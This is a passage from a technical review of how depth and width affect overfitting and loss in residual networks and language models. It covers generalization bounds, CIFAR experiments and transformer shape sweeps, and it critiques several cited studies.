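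Cheng and colleagues suggest that, close to the deepest model, the penalty depends only on the new block's capacity, since the rest of the network hardly changes. This would reduce the penalty, but not enough, because even a block in the narrowest stage of the smallest network has 288 convolution weights, and the same formula then gives 2E about equal to B. The argument also treats the old weights as fixed, although training has fitted them to the same images.

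Bounds that count weights are usually loose, so these figures are poor estimates of how much real networks overfit. They do show that the theorem can't be used to predict the experimental results, only to decide what kind of pattern to look for.

### The image experiments

Cheng and colleagues trained convolutional residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The networks have three stages, and the number of channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) doubles from one stage to the next.

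The experiment varied depth from 8 to 104 layers in steps of six and used nine widths, from 4 to 64 channels in the first stage. Each of the 153 shapes was trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, for a total of 765 networks. This repeated grid could be used to test for an interaction between depth and width, but the paper presents the results as curves and doesn't calculate how the gain from added layers changes with width.

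Larger networks generally had lower test losses on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the loss fell at first as layers were added and then rose again at large depths. This rise was clearest in narrow networks, while wide ones improved more steadily with depth. On CIFAR-100 the loss didn't rise again within the range tested, and Cheng and colleagues think 104 layers may not have been deep enough. Widening the networks lowered the loss a great deal at first, especially in deep ones, but the loss then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues regard this as consistent with their theory, in which width can only make an existing gain more reliable. Many other mechanisms would also make the loss level off.

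Some training choices could have affected the shape of the curves. Every network started with a learning rate of 0.1, and the CompleteP experiments showed that, for transformers, a rate that doesn't suit the deepest networks can make depth look harmful. Training lasted up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), but after epoch 200 on CIFAR-10, or 300 on CIFAR-100, it stopped once the training loss improved by less than 0.00001 from one epoch to the next. Taken literally, this rule ends a run after a single epoch without improvement, so similar networks could have trained for quite different lengths of time. Weight decay, which can limit overfitting, was only 0.00001, one-fiftieth of the value Liu, Zhang and colleagues used in their own CIFAR experiments.

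### Other explanations for the rebound

If an added block has no useful gradient, it can keep its output at zero, so the theory predicts that the test loss will level off rather than rise. Any rise has to come from overfitting, which the theorem allows but doesn't predict, or from the training procedure.

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found a similar rebound and explained it differently. They trained residual networks of 10 to 100 layers on half of CIFAR-10, with three seeds per shape. At widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels, the test loss fell and then rose as they added layers. At width 8 it only levelled off. They note that networks at the three larger widths could reach nearly zero training loss, but those at width 8 still hadn't at large depths. In their account, extra depth begins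 to raise test loss once a network can fit its training data perfectly.

This would explain why CIFAR-100 showed no rebound. It has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each, so a network may need to be larger before it fits the training set perfectly. A rebound caused by a lack of width should be worst in narrow networks, whereas one caused by fitting the data perfectly should begin at smaller depths in wide networks, because they reach a perfect fit with fewer layers. Cheng and colleagues could check which explanation holds using the networks they already have, by plotting the training loss next to the test loss for each width.

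Nichani and colleagues also found the rebound in a kernel method that is equivalent, under certain conditions, to training an infinitely wide convolutional network. They could run it only on small samples, such as 500 photographs of planes and trucks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that enough width always makes depth safe. *Branch Scaling Manifests as Implicit Architectural Regularization for Improving Generalization* adds a theoretical result that wide residual networks become unable to learn as depth grows if the scale of each block's contribution stays constant. On this account, the remedy for excessive depth is to change the residual branches. If their scale shrinks quickly with depth and training stops early, the networks can generalise about as well as any method.

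Earlier experiments on the same images disagree about whether more depth does harm. In *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), networks eight or ten times the usual width improved steadily from 16 to 28 layers, but accuracy fell at 40 layers, and at eight times the usual width it was lower than with 22. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that more depth, more width or both gave better networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the larger ImageNet collection. The networks differ in training recipe and in where the added layers go, which could account for much of the disagreement. Nichani and colleagues put most of their extra blocks in the third of four stages, where they found that adding blocks did more harm than in the first.

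The choice of loss may also contribute. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving the correct class a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the loss on that image from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, although the answer is wrong either way. A deeper network trained for hundreds of epochs may be more confident in its errors. Cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, since Nichani and colleagues saw the rebound with squared error, which limits the penalty.

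### What a shrinking gradient measures

To check that the signal fades with depth, Cheng and colleagues measured the length of the average gradient just before the final layer of each network. At every width, it fell as depth increased, quickly at first and then more slowly. The signal was larger in wider networks, and at large depths it fluctuated more in narrow ones.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient at this point has a simple form:

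q = Uᵀ(p − y)

where U is the final weight matrix, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99 per cent, no entry of p − y is larger than 0.01. Gradients therefore shrink whenever the network fits its examples better, whether or not another block would help.

Averaging makes the measurement even harder to interpret. Standard residual networks have a bias for each class in the final layer, so at a minimum of the training loss, the average predicted probability of each class equals its frequency in the training set. The averages of p − y and q are then both zero at every depth and width. In practice, training stops a little short of the minimum, so the measured length may mostly reflect how far short it stopped.

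The assumption about noise has a similar problem. For width to help, the variance v in any one direction must not grow with the number of entries in q. Cheng and colleagues support this by showing that the covariances between pairs of entries are nearly all close to zero, but many small correlations can still produce a large variance in one direction. In one of their examples, the vector before the first block has 16 channels of 32 by 32 pixels, or 16,384 entries. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, the variance in the direction that the entries share would be about 165 times that of a single entry. Just before the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network, q is a combination of the ten rows of U, however wide the network is. Signal and noise then lie in the same few dimensions, so extra width can't average the noise away.

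Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a better measure, the root mean square of the gradient over individual examples, which doesn't let positive and negative gradients cancel. They take its largest value over all the places a block could be added. This measure also falls as the loss falls, so a low value could mean either that extra depth is no longer useful or that the network already fits well. They find that further blocks bring little or no improvement once the measure is below about 0.005, which happened at about 16 blocks on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. A 104-layer network has 51 blocks, so this counts against the suggestion that CIFAR-100 showed no rebound because the networks weren't deep enough.

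### Inserting a block directly

The theorem compares a trained network with an enlarged version of the same network. The 765 networks appear to have been trained separately from random starting weights, so a difference between a 50-layer and a 56-layer network also reflects differences in how training went. Liu, Zhang and colleagues object to comparisons of separately trained networks in general for this reason. In their own results, three language models with 700, 701 and 702 blocks had test losses of 2.22, 2.83 and 2.07, and adding one block to about 700 is very unlikely to cause changes that large.

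They therefore tested the comparison model directly. They inserted a block with initially zero output into each of four trained CIFAR-10 networks and froze everything except the block's last matrix. They fitted that matrix to bring the block's output as close as possible to −0.001 times the gradient q of each training image, then measured the losses without further training.

| Layers before insertion | Training loss before | Fall in training loss | Fall in test loss |
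|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0427 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
| 14 | 0.0392 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 ± 0.0011 |
| 20 | 0.0251 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 ± 0.0005 |
| 34 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | −0.0004 ± 0.0005 |

The training loss fell every time, as the theory predicts. The changes in test loss were all within or close to the measurement error, and in the two deeper networks the test loss rose slightly. The steps were deliberately tiny, so the experiment confirms that the comparison model exists but not that its advantage extends to new images. The reductions in training loss were also thousands of times smaller than the 2E the theorem would require for even the smallest network.

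In a second experiment, the whole network was trained after the insertion and compared with a network of the same final shape trained from scratch. Across four shapes, the average training losses were nearly equal, at 0.0066 for the grown networks and 0.0072 for those trained from scratch, but the average test losses were 0.258 and 0.292. Two networks of the same depth and width can therefore differ by 0.03 nats because of how they were trained, which could hide a small effect of shape. The grown networks had the advantage of earlier training as shallower networks, so the comparison doesn't show that growing is the better use of computation. It also leaves out the shallower networks' losses before insertion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new block.

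All of these insertions were made in networks of the same width. To test the role that Cheng and colleagues claim for width, one would need to grow networks of several widths from the same depth, repeat the runs, and check whether test loss falls more, or more reliably, after each insertion in the wider networks.

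## How much depth and width cost in overfitting

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues bounds the gap between training and test loss by counting weights, which makes the bound far too large to be useful. Other bounds use the size of the weights instead of their number, and they differ on whether depth or width adds more to the gap. In several experiments on small image datasets, excess depth raised the test error but excess width did not.

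### Counting weights and measuring their size

For a ReLU network of depth ℓ and width m trained on n examples, parameter counting limits the gap between training and test error to roughly ℓm/√n, according to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019). Doubling either dimension doubles this limit, but doubling the width adds far more weights, so each weight added through depth raises the limit more. If the number of weights stays fixed, the limit grows with depth as √ℓ.

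Such a bound is useless for most modern networks, which have more weights than training examples. Bounds based on the size of the weights might do better, as they do for linear predictors. If the weight vector has length at most M and every input has length at most B, the gap is at most of order MB/√n, whatever the input dimension. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) gives a reason to hope for a similar bound for deep networks. If the output of a linear predictor passes through a ReLU and then a hundred more layers of width 1, those layers can only rescale a single number, so a good bound shouldn't grow with the number of these layers.

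The usual proof measures how well a class of networks can match random plus and minus signs on the training examples, then removes one layer at a time. Each removal multiplies the measure by at most twice the layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Over ℓ layers, the factors of 2 multiply to 2^ℓ. Golowich and colleagues instead remove the layers from an exponential of the same quantity and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 contribute only a term proportional to ℓ, which a good choice of a free constant reduces to √ℓ.

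Here is how much four bounds grow with depth. In the last three, the product of the layers' norms is 1. The third uses the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

| Type of bound | Depth factor, 10 layers | Depth factor, 40 layers | Explicit width factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting weights | 10 | 40 | m |
| Frobenius norms, older proof | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | None |
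| Spectral norms | At least 32 | At least 253 | Logarithmic |
| Frobenius norms, newer proof | 3.2 | 6.3 | None |

The small factors in the last row depend on the assumption about the norms. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product of the norms is 2^ℓ, which again grows exponentially with depth. Realistic norms are much larger. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of random weights with variance 1/1,024, which keeps a signal stable in a linear network, has a Frobenius norm of about 32, and the product of five such norms is about 34 million. For layers like these, the product grows as m^(ℓ/2), so width affects the bound even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Spectral norms grow much less with width, but Golowich and colleagues prove that a bound that limits only spectral norms must still include a factor of at least order √m in the worst case.

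Golowich and colleagues also derive a bound with no depth factor, but it shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). With 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, it is tighter than the √ℓ bound only above about 224 layers, even if its logarithmic factor is as small as 1. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the √ℓ bound so that the explicit dependence on depth often disappears. Golowich and colleagues prove that some dependence on the product of the norms is unavoidable in general.

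### Bounds that rise as test error falls

Nagarajan and Kolter raise a more basic objection to bounds based on norms. They trained networks with 5 layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the number of training images. They updated the weights after every image and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly by a fixed margin.

As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Two well-known bounds that contain this product grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as many images, the test error falls by 63 per cent while these bounds rise almost fivefold or more. Because they rise as the error falls, their dependence on depth and width is also poor evidence about real networks. Bounds based on parameter counts at least fall with more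 data. The norm bounds did better with larger training batches, so the problem depends partly on how the network is trained.

These bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning they hold at once for every network in some class. Nagarajan and Kolter construct examples in which this approach fails even when the class contains only the networks that training actually produces. All the trained classifiers have a test error of at most some small ε, but any two-sided uniform bound on them is at least 1 − ε. Each classifier is right about nearly all new inputs but wrong about a particular set of inputs closely related to its own training set. That set was as likely to be drawn as the training sample as the real one, so a uniform bound has to allow for it. The examples don't rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

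### A separate bound for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by giving each trained network its own measure of complexity. In simplified form, their bound on the gap is

√( (1/n) × Σ_k (m_(k−1) + m_k) r_(k−1) )

where m_k is the width of layer k, and r_(k−1) is the effective rank of the vectors entering it. The effective rank is the number of directions in which these vectors vary noticeably. If they vary in all m directions, the bound is about √(2ℓm²/n), much the same as counting weights. If they vary in only ten directions however wide the layer is, the bound grows as √m. It can even fall as the network gets wider, provided that the effective rank falls fast enough.

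Li and Xu tested width on MNIST with networks of nine hidden layers. The first two layers always had width 2,048, and the width of the other seven ranged from 64 to 4,096. They tested depth on CIFAR-10 with ResNets (convolutional residual networks) of 20 to 110 layers. The gap in the table is test error minus training error, in percentage points.

| Network | Weights | Gap | Complexity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
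| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 2.1 | 64 million |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 1.9 | 53 million |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 2.1 | 48 million |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.27 million | 7.5 | 8.8 million |
| CIFAR-10, 44 layers | 0.66 million | 6.3 | 6.3 million |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.7 million | 5.8 | 2.6 million |

In these sweeps, widening the networks until they had 19 times as many weights had no clear effect on the gap between training and test performance, and adding depth reduced it. Both sweeps used weight decay, and the CIFAR-10 runs also used randomly shifted and mirrored images, which makes overfitting less likely.

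The theory explains these results less well than the falling complexity measure suggests. With 60,000 training images and a constant of 1, a complexity of 48 million gives a bound of about 28 on a difference between two error rates, which can't exceed 1. The simplified formula also doesn't reproduce the downward trend on MNIST. Its sum, calculated from the published effective ranks, rises by about 20 per cent between widths 64 and 4,096, so the fall in the full measure must come from logarithmic factors that the simplified formula leaves out.

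The effective ranks also depend on a resolution that Li and Xu choose separately for each network. In the 110-layer ResNet, most layers have an effective rank of zero, which means only that all their variation falls below the chosen resolution. Some of the apparent simplification with depth may therefore come from a coarser resolution.

Li and Xu also didn't vary the number of training examples, so they haven't shown that their measure passes the test that earlier bounds failed. The version of the bound that needs only training data also relies on an unproved condition about how well the sample reveals the directions used by new data.

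### Balancing approximation against variance

A bound can help explain why depth adds more overfitting in some cases than in others, even if it is too loose to predict the gap. In *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) keep the kind of layer fixed and change only how many are stacked. They prove that the overfitting added by depth depends on how many distinguishable functions the stack can produce.

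In one example, a layer takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns either x/4 or (x + 3)/4. Both options shrink distances by a factor of four, so the last four layers determine the output to within 0.004. Adding more layers at the start therefore produces almost no new functions and hardly any new ways to overfit. If the layers instead stretch part of the interval and collapse the rest, the number of distinguishable functions doubles with each layer, a difference that the number of weights per layer doesn't explain.

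When signals stay within a bounded range, the bound on overfitting does not grow with depth if the layers shrink distances. For more general layers, with depth ℓ and n training examples, it grows roughly as √(ℓ/n) if the layers don't expand distances and as ℓ/√n if they do. Sonoda and colleagues balance this bound against the approximation error, the error that remains even with the best possible weights. If the approximation error falls as 1/ℓ² and the overfitting bound grows as √(ℓ/n), their sum is smallest at a depth of about 1.7 × n^(1/5), or 7 layers for a thousand examples and 28 for a million. Beyond that depth, the combined bound gets worse. If the overfitting bound is constant, extra layers eventually bring little benefit but do no harm.

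The best depth in this analysis can rise or fall with width. A fully connected layer of width m has about m² weights, which multiplies the overfitting by about m. If width changes nothing else, the best depth becomes proportional to (n/m²)^(1/5), and doubling the width lowers it by about 24 per cent. But widening the layers might also make each extra layer reduce the approximation error more, and the best depth rises if this effect is strong enough. Sonoda and colleagues note that the relationship need not go in one direction, and they leave the joint choice of depth and width open. We can't use their theory to determine whether deeper networks need to be wider unless we already know how width changes the error reduction from each extra layer.

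An earlier paper, *On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2015), used a similar balance to explain why test error in its experiments first fell and then rose as depth increased. Deeper networks fitted the training examples better, but they also had a larger capacity term in the paper's bound.

### Networks drawn at random

When test error rises with depth, the cause may be the architecture, or it may be that training tends to find the worse of the networks that fit the data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, separate these explanations by drawing all of a network's weights at random until it classifies every training image correctly. Repeating this gives a sample of the networks that fit the data, without any influence from gradient descent.

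Guessing is practical only with very few training images. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 or birds and ships, with at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. They tested a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. For each setting they collected 100 networks that fitted the data, and repeated this with four different sets of training images.

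| Change | Test accuracy of random networks | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| More width | About the same | Higher |
| More depth | Lower | The same or lower |

In this setting, the first row is strong evidence that extra weights don't cause overfitting by themselves. Wide random networks were as likely to fit the training images as narrow ones, and among the networks that fit, wide and narrow ones were about equally accurate on new images. Gradient descent did better in wide networks because it found solutions with more room between the training images and the boundary separating the classes. The narrowest network generalised well when Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 images, so good weights for it exist, but gradient descent doesn't find them with only a few images.

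Deeper random networks were less likely to fit the data, and those that did made more mistakes on new images. Gradient descent could compensate for this on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, but not on harder ones. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, but don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They expect deeper networks to do well with enough data, but can't test this by sampling random networks. They varied depth by removing the largest remaining layer each time, which also changed the mix of layer types. Since they started from only one width for each architecture, the experiment can't show whether a wider network would tolerate more layers.

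### Too much depth in image networks

Nichani and colleagues found the same contrast between depth and width with far more data. In ResNets that already fitted 25,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly, too much depth raised the test loss, but extra width lowered the test error. They attribute the harm to the capacity of deep networks, not to difficulty in training them.

Their own theory suggests a different mechanism. They analyse convolutional networks with unlimited width and no nonlinear functions. At any depth, such a network computes a linear function of the pixels, so extra layers only change which of the many perfect fits training selects. With the usual padding of zeros around the image, deeper networks rely less on relationships between neighbouring pixels. On MNIST digits, the test loss was lowest at about the depth where this reliance best matched the task. If the image instead wraps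 around at its edges, the reliance doesn't change with depth. Because the class of functions doesn't grow with depth, a bound on its size can't account for this effect on test loss.

*Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (2013) gives further evidence that the number of weights alone does not explain overfitting. Its networks apply the same weights in every layer, so extra layers add no parameters. On CIFAR-10, the test error still rose at 8 layers while the training error kept falling. The test error did not rise this way on a dataset of house numbers.

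The paper that introduced residual networks included a 1,202-layer network that generalised worse than shallower ones, as Nichani and colleagues point out. The much wider networks in *Wide Residual Networks* were already past their best depth at 40 layers, but in Li and Xu's sweep, ResNets of ordinary width were still improving at 110. These results don't suggest that depth hurts only when a network is too narrow. Li and Xu's ResNets also made practically no errors on the training images from 56 layers on, yet their test error kept falling, whereas Nichani and colleagues' account would suggest that extra depth starts to hurt once a network fits its training data perfectly. The training recipes differ too much for these comparisons to identify the cause of the harm.

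*The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) compares residual networks with plain ones. It defines effective depth as the average number of layers along the paths through a network, and estimates it as 18 for a 34-layer ResNet, because residual connections let signals skip blocks. In VGG, an older design without such connections, effective depth equals full depth. On CIFAR-10, going from 16 to 19 layers raised VGG's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while going from 34 to 50 layers raised ResNet's by 2.9.

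This is weak evidence about overfitting. Fischer and Pitts partly attribute VGG's plateau to difficulty in training, and with eight models they can't show that effective depth predicts accuracy better than the number of layers. The accuracies are also puzzling. They range from 69 to 76 per cent, whereas Li and Xu's much smaller ResNets reach 92 to 94 per cent on the same dataset. Fischer and Pitts's ResNet figures closely resemble those usually quoted for the same models on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

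### Training on each piece of text once

Image experiments often show a network the same picture hundreds of times. Developers of large language models often train on most of their text only once, which removes the main source of the gap between training and test loss. The model hasn't seen a new batch when its loss is calculated, so on average that loss equals the test loss at that point in training, whatever the model's depth or width, provided that the training and test text come from the same source. A deep model may memorise a passage, but this can't make its training loss misleadingly low unless the passage appears again.

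A finite amount of text still limits what the model can learn. A larger network may need more updates to make good use of its extra layers. If training stops too early, both its training and test losses will be high, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

The gap can return when developers repeat a limited supply of text, fine-tune on a small dataset, or train on a collection full of near-duplicates, because the model can lower its training loss by memorising passages. In these cases, the number of distinct tokens matters as well as the number processed. In the example based on Sonoda and colleagues' theory, the best depth grows as n^(1/5). The best depth for twenty passes over 5 billion tokens would therefore be only 55 per cent of the best depth for 100 billion distinct tokens. This is only an illustration, since neighbouring tokens are far from independent examples.

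Repeated training data may have affected the transformer experiments of Levine and colleagues. They trained each network on about 66 billion tokens from English Wikipedia, which has a few billion words, so each network must have seen the text at least ten times. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the poor results of their smallest deep networks, which had about a thousand distinct tokens per weight. It is harder to rule out for their largest networks, which had fewer than ten distinct tokens per weight.

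## Language models of equal size and different shape

When a language model is trained on most of its text only once, its training and test losses stay close, so researchers can compare shapes by a single loss. They usually hold the number of weights roughly constant and trade width for depth. These studies consistently find that a model can be too shallow or too deep for its size, but they differ on the best depth and how fast it grows with model size.

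### The early finding that shape matters little

Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss depends strongly on size and only weakly on shape. They compared two models that each had about 1.4 billion weights in their layers. The model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of the model with 48 layers of width 1,600. Most later scaling laws did not include shape.

A 3 per cent gap in loss is larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as models grow. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 50 per cent more weights. A badly chosen shape can therefore waste up to a third of a model's weights.

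### Shapes near 1 billion parameters

McLeish and colleagues built their Gemstones suite to cover a wider range of shapes than earlier scaling studies. Its 22 shapes range from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, from 3 to 80 layers, and from 256 to 3,072 in width. They trained each one on 350 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion, for a total of more than 4,000. They divided the learning rate by m√ℓ, a rule they had checked in short runs on four extreme shapes. The scaling law in their main analysis relates loss to parameters and tokens, so their evidence about shape comes from comparing models directly.

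One study compared three shapes of language model with about 1 billion parameters each: 8 layers of width 2,560, 18 of width 1,792 and 36 of width 1,280. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose with depth for about the same amount of computation. Among the study's models of 500 million parameters or more, the deeper ones also had lower losses on four collections of web text.

Two details favoured the deep models. McLeish and colleagues matched total parameters, and embeddings take up a larger share of a wide model, so the 36-layer model has about 12 per cent more weights in its layers than the 8-layer one. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, that difference would lower the loss by roughly 0.9 per cent. Some of the widest models also had sudden jumps in loss during training, and the team had to return to earlier checkpoints and adjust the learning rates of the most extreme shapes.

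Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared only two shapes while designing a small model for the Chinese video platform Bilibili. Both had 1.01 billion weights outside the embeddings, one in 36 layers and the other in 9. The 36-layer model had the higher average benchmark score throughout training. They did not test at what depth adding layers stops helping.

Fahim and Karim, who argue that current models are too deep, trained five shapes near 1 billion parameters and five near 3 billion.

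| Layers, 1 billion | Loss | Layers, 3 billion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A parabola in the logarithm of depth, drawn through the losses at 12, 24 and 48 layers, puts the loss of a 9-layer model about 0.045 nats above that of a 36-layer one, which agrees with the comparison by Li and colleagues. It also shows that 8 layers are clearly too few, as McLeish and colleagues found, but it gives 18 and 36 layers about the same loss, whereas they found 36 better. Fahim and Karim's warning applies mainly to models of 64 or 80 layers, and neither of the other teams reports a model that deep at this size.

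The ranking also depends on which resource an engineer wants to save. When McLeish and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours instead of arithmetic operations, wide models reached a given loss sooner. Layers have to run one after another, and the researchers' software split each layer across several processors instead of assigning different layers to different processors. They expect that other ways of dividing the work could change this result. Deeper models of the same size also use more memory during training. Li and colleagues point out that for ℓ layers of width m, the stored intermediate values grow as ℓm while the weights grow as ℓm², so increasing the number of layers from 9 to 36 at a fixed size doubles the memory for those values.

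### A sweep that checked the learning rate

Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent test of standard transformers. They trained five shapes at each of two sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, for comparison with the model they propose in *Loopback Transformer*, which applies the same blocks more than once.

| Layers | Width, 374 million | Weights in layers | Width, 778 million | Weights in layers |
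|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 289 million | 1,856 | 677 million |
| 24 | 1,024 | 308 million | 1,536 | 680 million |
| 32 | 896 | 323 million | 1,344 | 694 million |
| 48 | 768 | 340 million | 1,088 | 709 million |
| 64 | 640 | 325 million | 960 | 708 million |

Models with 24 layers had the lowest loss at both sizes, 374 million and 778 million parameters. The loss with 64 layers was 0.076 nats higher at the smaller size and 0.035 nats higher at the larger. Two runs of the smaller 24-layer model with different random seeds differed by only 0.006 nats, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

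The 64-layer models did worse even though their smaller embeddings leave them with 4 or 5 per cent more weights in their layers than the 24-layer models. At the smaller model size, they also use roughly 16 per cent more computation per token, because the computation needed to compare tokens in attention grows as ℓm.

A poorly chosen learning rate does not seem to be the cause either. At 374 million parameters, Ouyang and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.002 for every depth. In shorter runs with 48 and 64 layers, both 0.001 and 0.003 gave worse results. At 778 million, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.0015 lowered the loss slightly at 16, 24 and 32 layers but raised it by 0.008 at 48. Choosing the better of these rates for each depth would therefore have widened the gap between shallow and deep models. They do not report testing a lower rate for the deepest models at this size.

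Settings other than the learning rate may also need to change with depth. CompleteP also shrinks each block's output, and in Dey and colleagues' experiments it removed nearly half of the extra loss in a very deep model. Ouyang and colleagues see a similar effect from their design, which gives less weight to the outputs of earlier passes through the repeated blocks. At 374 million parameters, its loss with 64 layers is only about 0.026 above its lowest, and at 778 million its best tested depth is 48 layers. The best depth for a model of a given size therefore depends partly on its residual connections.

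### Byte-level models and particle physics

Much smaller models can perform best with much greater depth. In the sweep by Sun and colleagues, the best shape at 50 million parameters had 40 layers, which implies a width of about 320. At the same size, Dey and colleagues found that 16 layers of width 512 worked best.

Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used single bytes as tokens, with a vocabulary of 256 and passages of 256 bytes. Such a model scores only 256 possible next tokens, so a short vector may be enough. It also has to assemble words from letters, which may take extra layers. Their models' attention heads each had a width of 4, compared with 64 in the models of Ouyang and colleagues. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because Sun and colleagues did not tune for depth, and skipping that usually hurts deep models.

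Their formula for the best depth is 5.3 × (N/1,000,000)^0.459, so width grows as N^0.27. They fitted it to the losses of all 152 shapes, and it does not closely follow the best ones. At 50 million parameters it gives 32 layers, while the best model had 40. From the smallest size to the largest, the depth of the best models grew roughly as N^0.37, close to the N^(1/3) that the additive loss formula predicts.

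The formula with separate depth and width terms predicted losses almost as well as the one with a shifting best depth, and was better for choosing a shape. The shapes chosen with it had losses on average 0.0016 nats above the best available, compared with 0.0060 for the other formula. It has no interaction between depth and width, so these data give no good reason to add one.

At the other extreme, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that the best depth hardly changes with model size. It trains transformers to identify the kind of particle that started a jet, which is a spray of particles formed in a high-energy collision. The model reads about 43 tracks and other detected objects per jet. Across four sizes from 10 million to 100 million parameters, the best aspect ratio m/ℓ grew roughly as √N.

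Since the width m is the aspect ratio times the depth ℓ, the parameter formula makes N proportional to the square of the aspect ratio times ℓ³. If the best aspect ratio grows as N^0.5, its square grows in proportion to N, so the best depth stays constant and all growth goes into width. Even if the aspect ratio grew as N^0.4, depth would grow only as N^0.07.

This study set each run's learning rate and batch size with rules fitted to smaller experiments. It used a refinement of CompleteP to transfer these settings between shapes. The best learning rate transferred well across widths but still fell with depth ℓ, roughly as 1/√ℓ, so the researchers corrected for this. The exponent remains uncertain because the study tested only four sizes and the minima were shallow. Jet classification may also need a fairly fixed number of processing steps, while a better language model can keep learning more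 complicated patterns in text.

### The growth rule in *The Depth Delusion*

Fahim and Karim state that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is the amount of computation. Their derivation does not support these exponents. It minimises

A/(12ℓm²)^α + B/T^δ

subject to C = 72ℓm²T, where T is the number of training tokens and A, B, α and δ are positive constants. Depth and width appear only in the product ℓm². Setting the derivative with respect to ℓ to zero therefore gives the same equation as doing so for m. The equation fixes the best number of parameters but not the shape, and any depth will do if the width matches it. Their penalty for excessive depth would distinguish between shapes, but the derivation assumes that depth is below the critical value, where the penalty is zero.

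They derive a shape by dividing one condition by the other and reading the result as a relation between exponents, which is not a valid step. The resulting formula gives depth and width the same exponent, 1/(2(1 + α/δ)). With their values of 0.076 for α and 0.095 for δ, both exponents are 0.28, but they state 0.12 for depth and 0.34 for width. Neither pair satisfies the equations they start from. The best N should grow as C^0.56, so the depth exponent plus twice the width exponent should equal 0.56. That sum is 0.83 for the formula's pair and 0.80 for the stated pair.

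The slow growth of depth in this rule is therefore not evidence for the logarithmic limit of Levine and colleagues, or for any other rule. The measured losses are more useful. A parabola through the lowest loss and its two neighbours puts the best depth at about 26 layers for 1 billion parameters and 33 for 3 billion, so the best depth grows roughly as N^0.24, though this estimate uses only two model sizes.

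Fahim and Karim are also inconsistent about critical depth. They say that the limit grows with width m as m^0.44, but they judge existing models by an approximation, 2.43 × ln(m), which grows much more slowly. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, the approximation gives 23 layers. A power law that agrees with the approximation at width 512 gives about 62, and the power law they fitted to the fading of gradients, 2.06 × m^0.44, gives about 130. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it is too deep by the first two formulas but not by the third.

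Near 7 billion parameters, the 64-layer model performed worse than the 32-layer one, but it was also narrower, with a width of 2,816 instead of 4,096. The comparison therefore does not separate the effects of the extra layers and the narrower vectors.

### Why the growth rules differ

The table compares the rules by how much a tenfold increase in N would multiply the best depth.

| Source | Model sizes | Growth of best depth | Effect of ten times the weights |
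|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.3 to 50 million | N^0.46 | × 2.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, best shapes | 0.3 to 50 million | N^0.37 | × 2.3 |
| Additive loss formula | Any | N^0.33 | × 2.2 |
| Levine and colleagues | 3 to 244 million | Slows with size | × 1.7 from 100 million to 1 billion |
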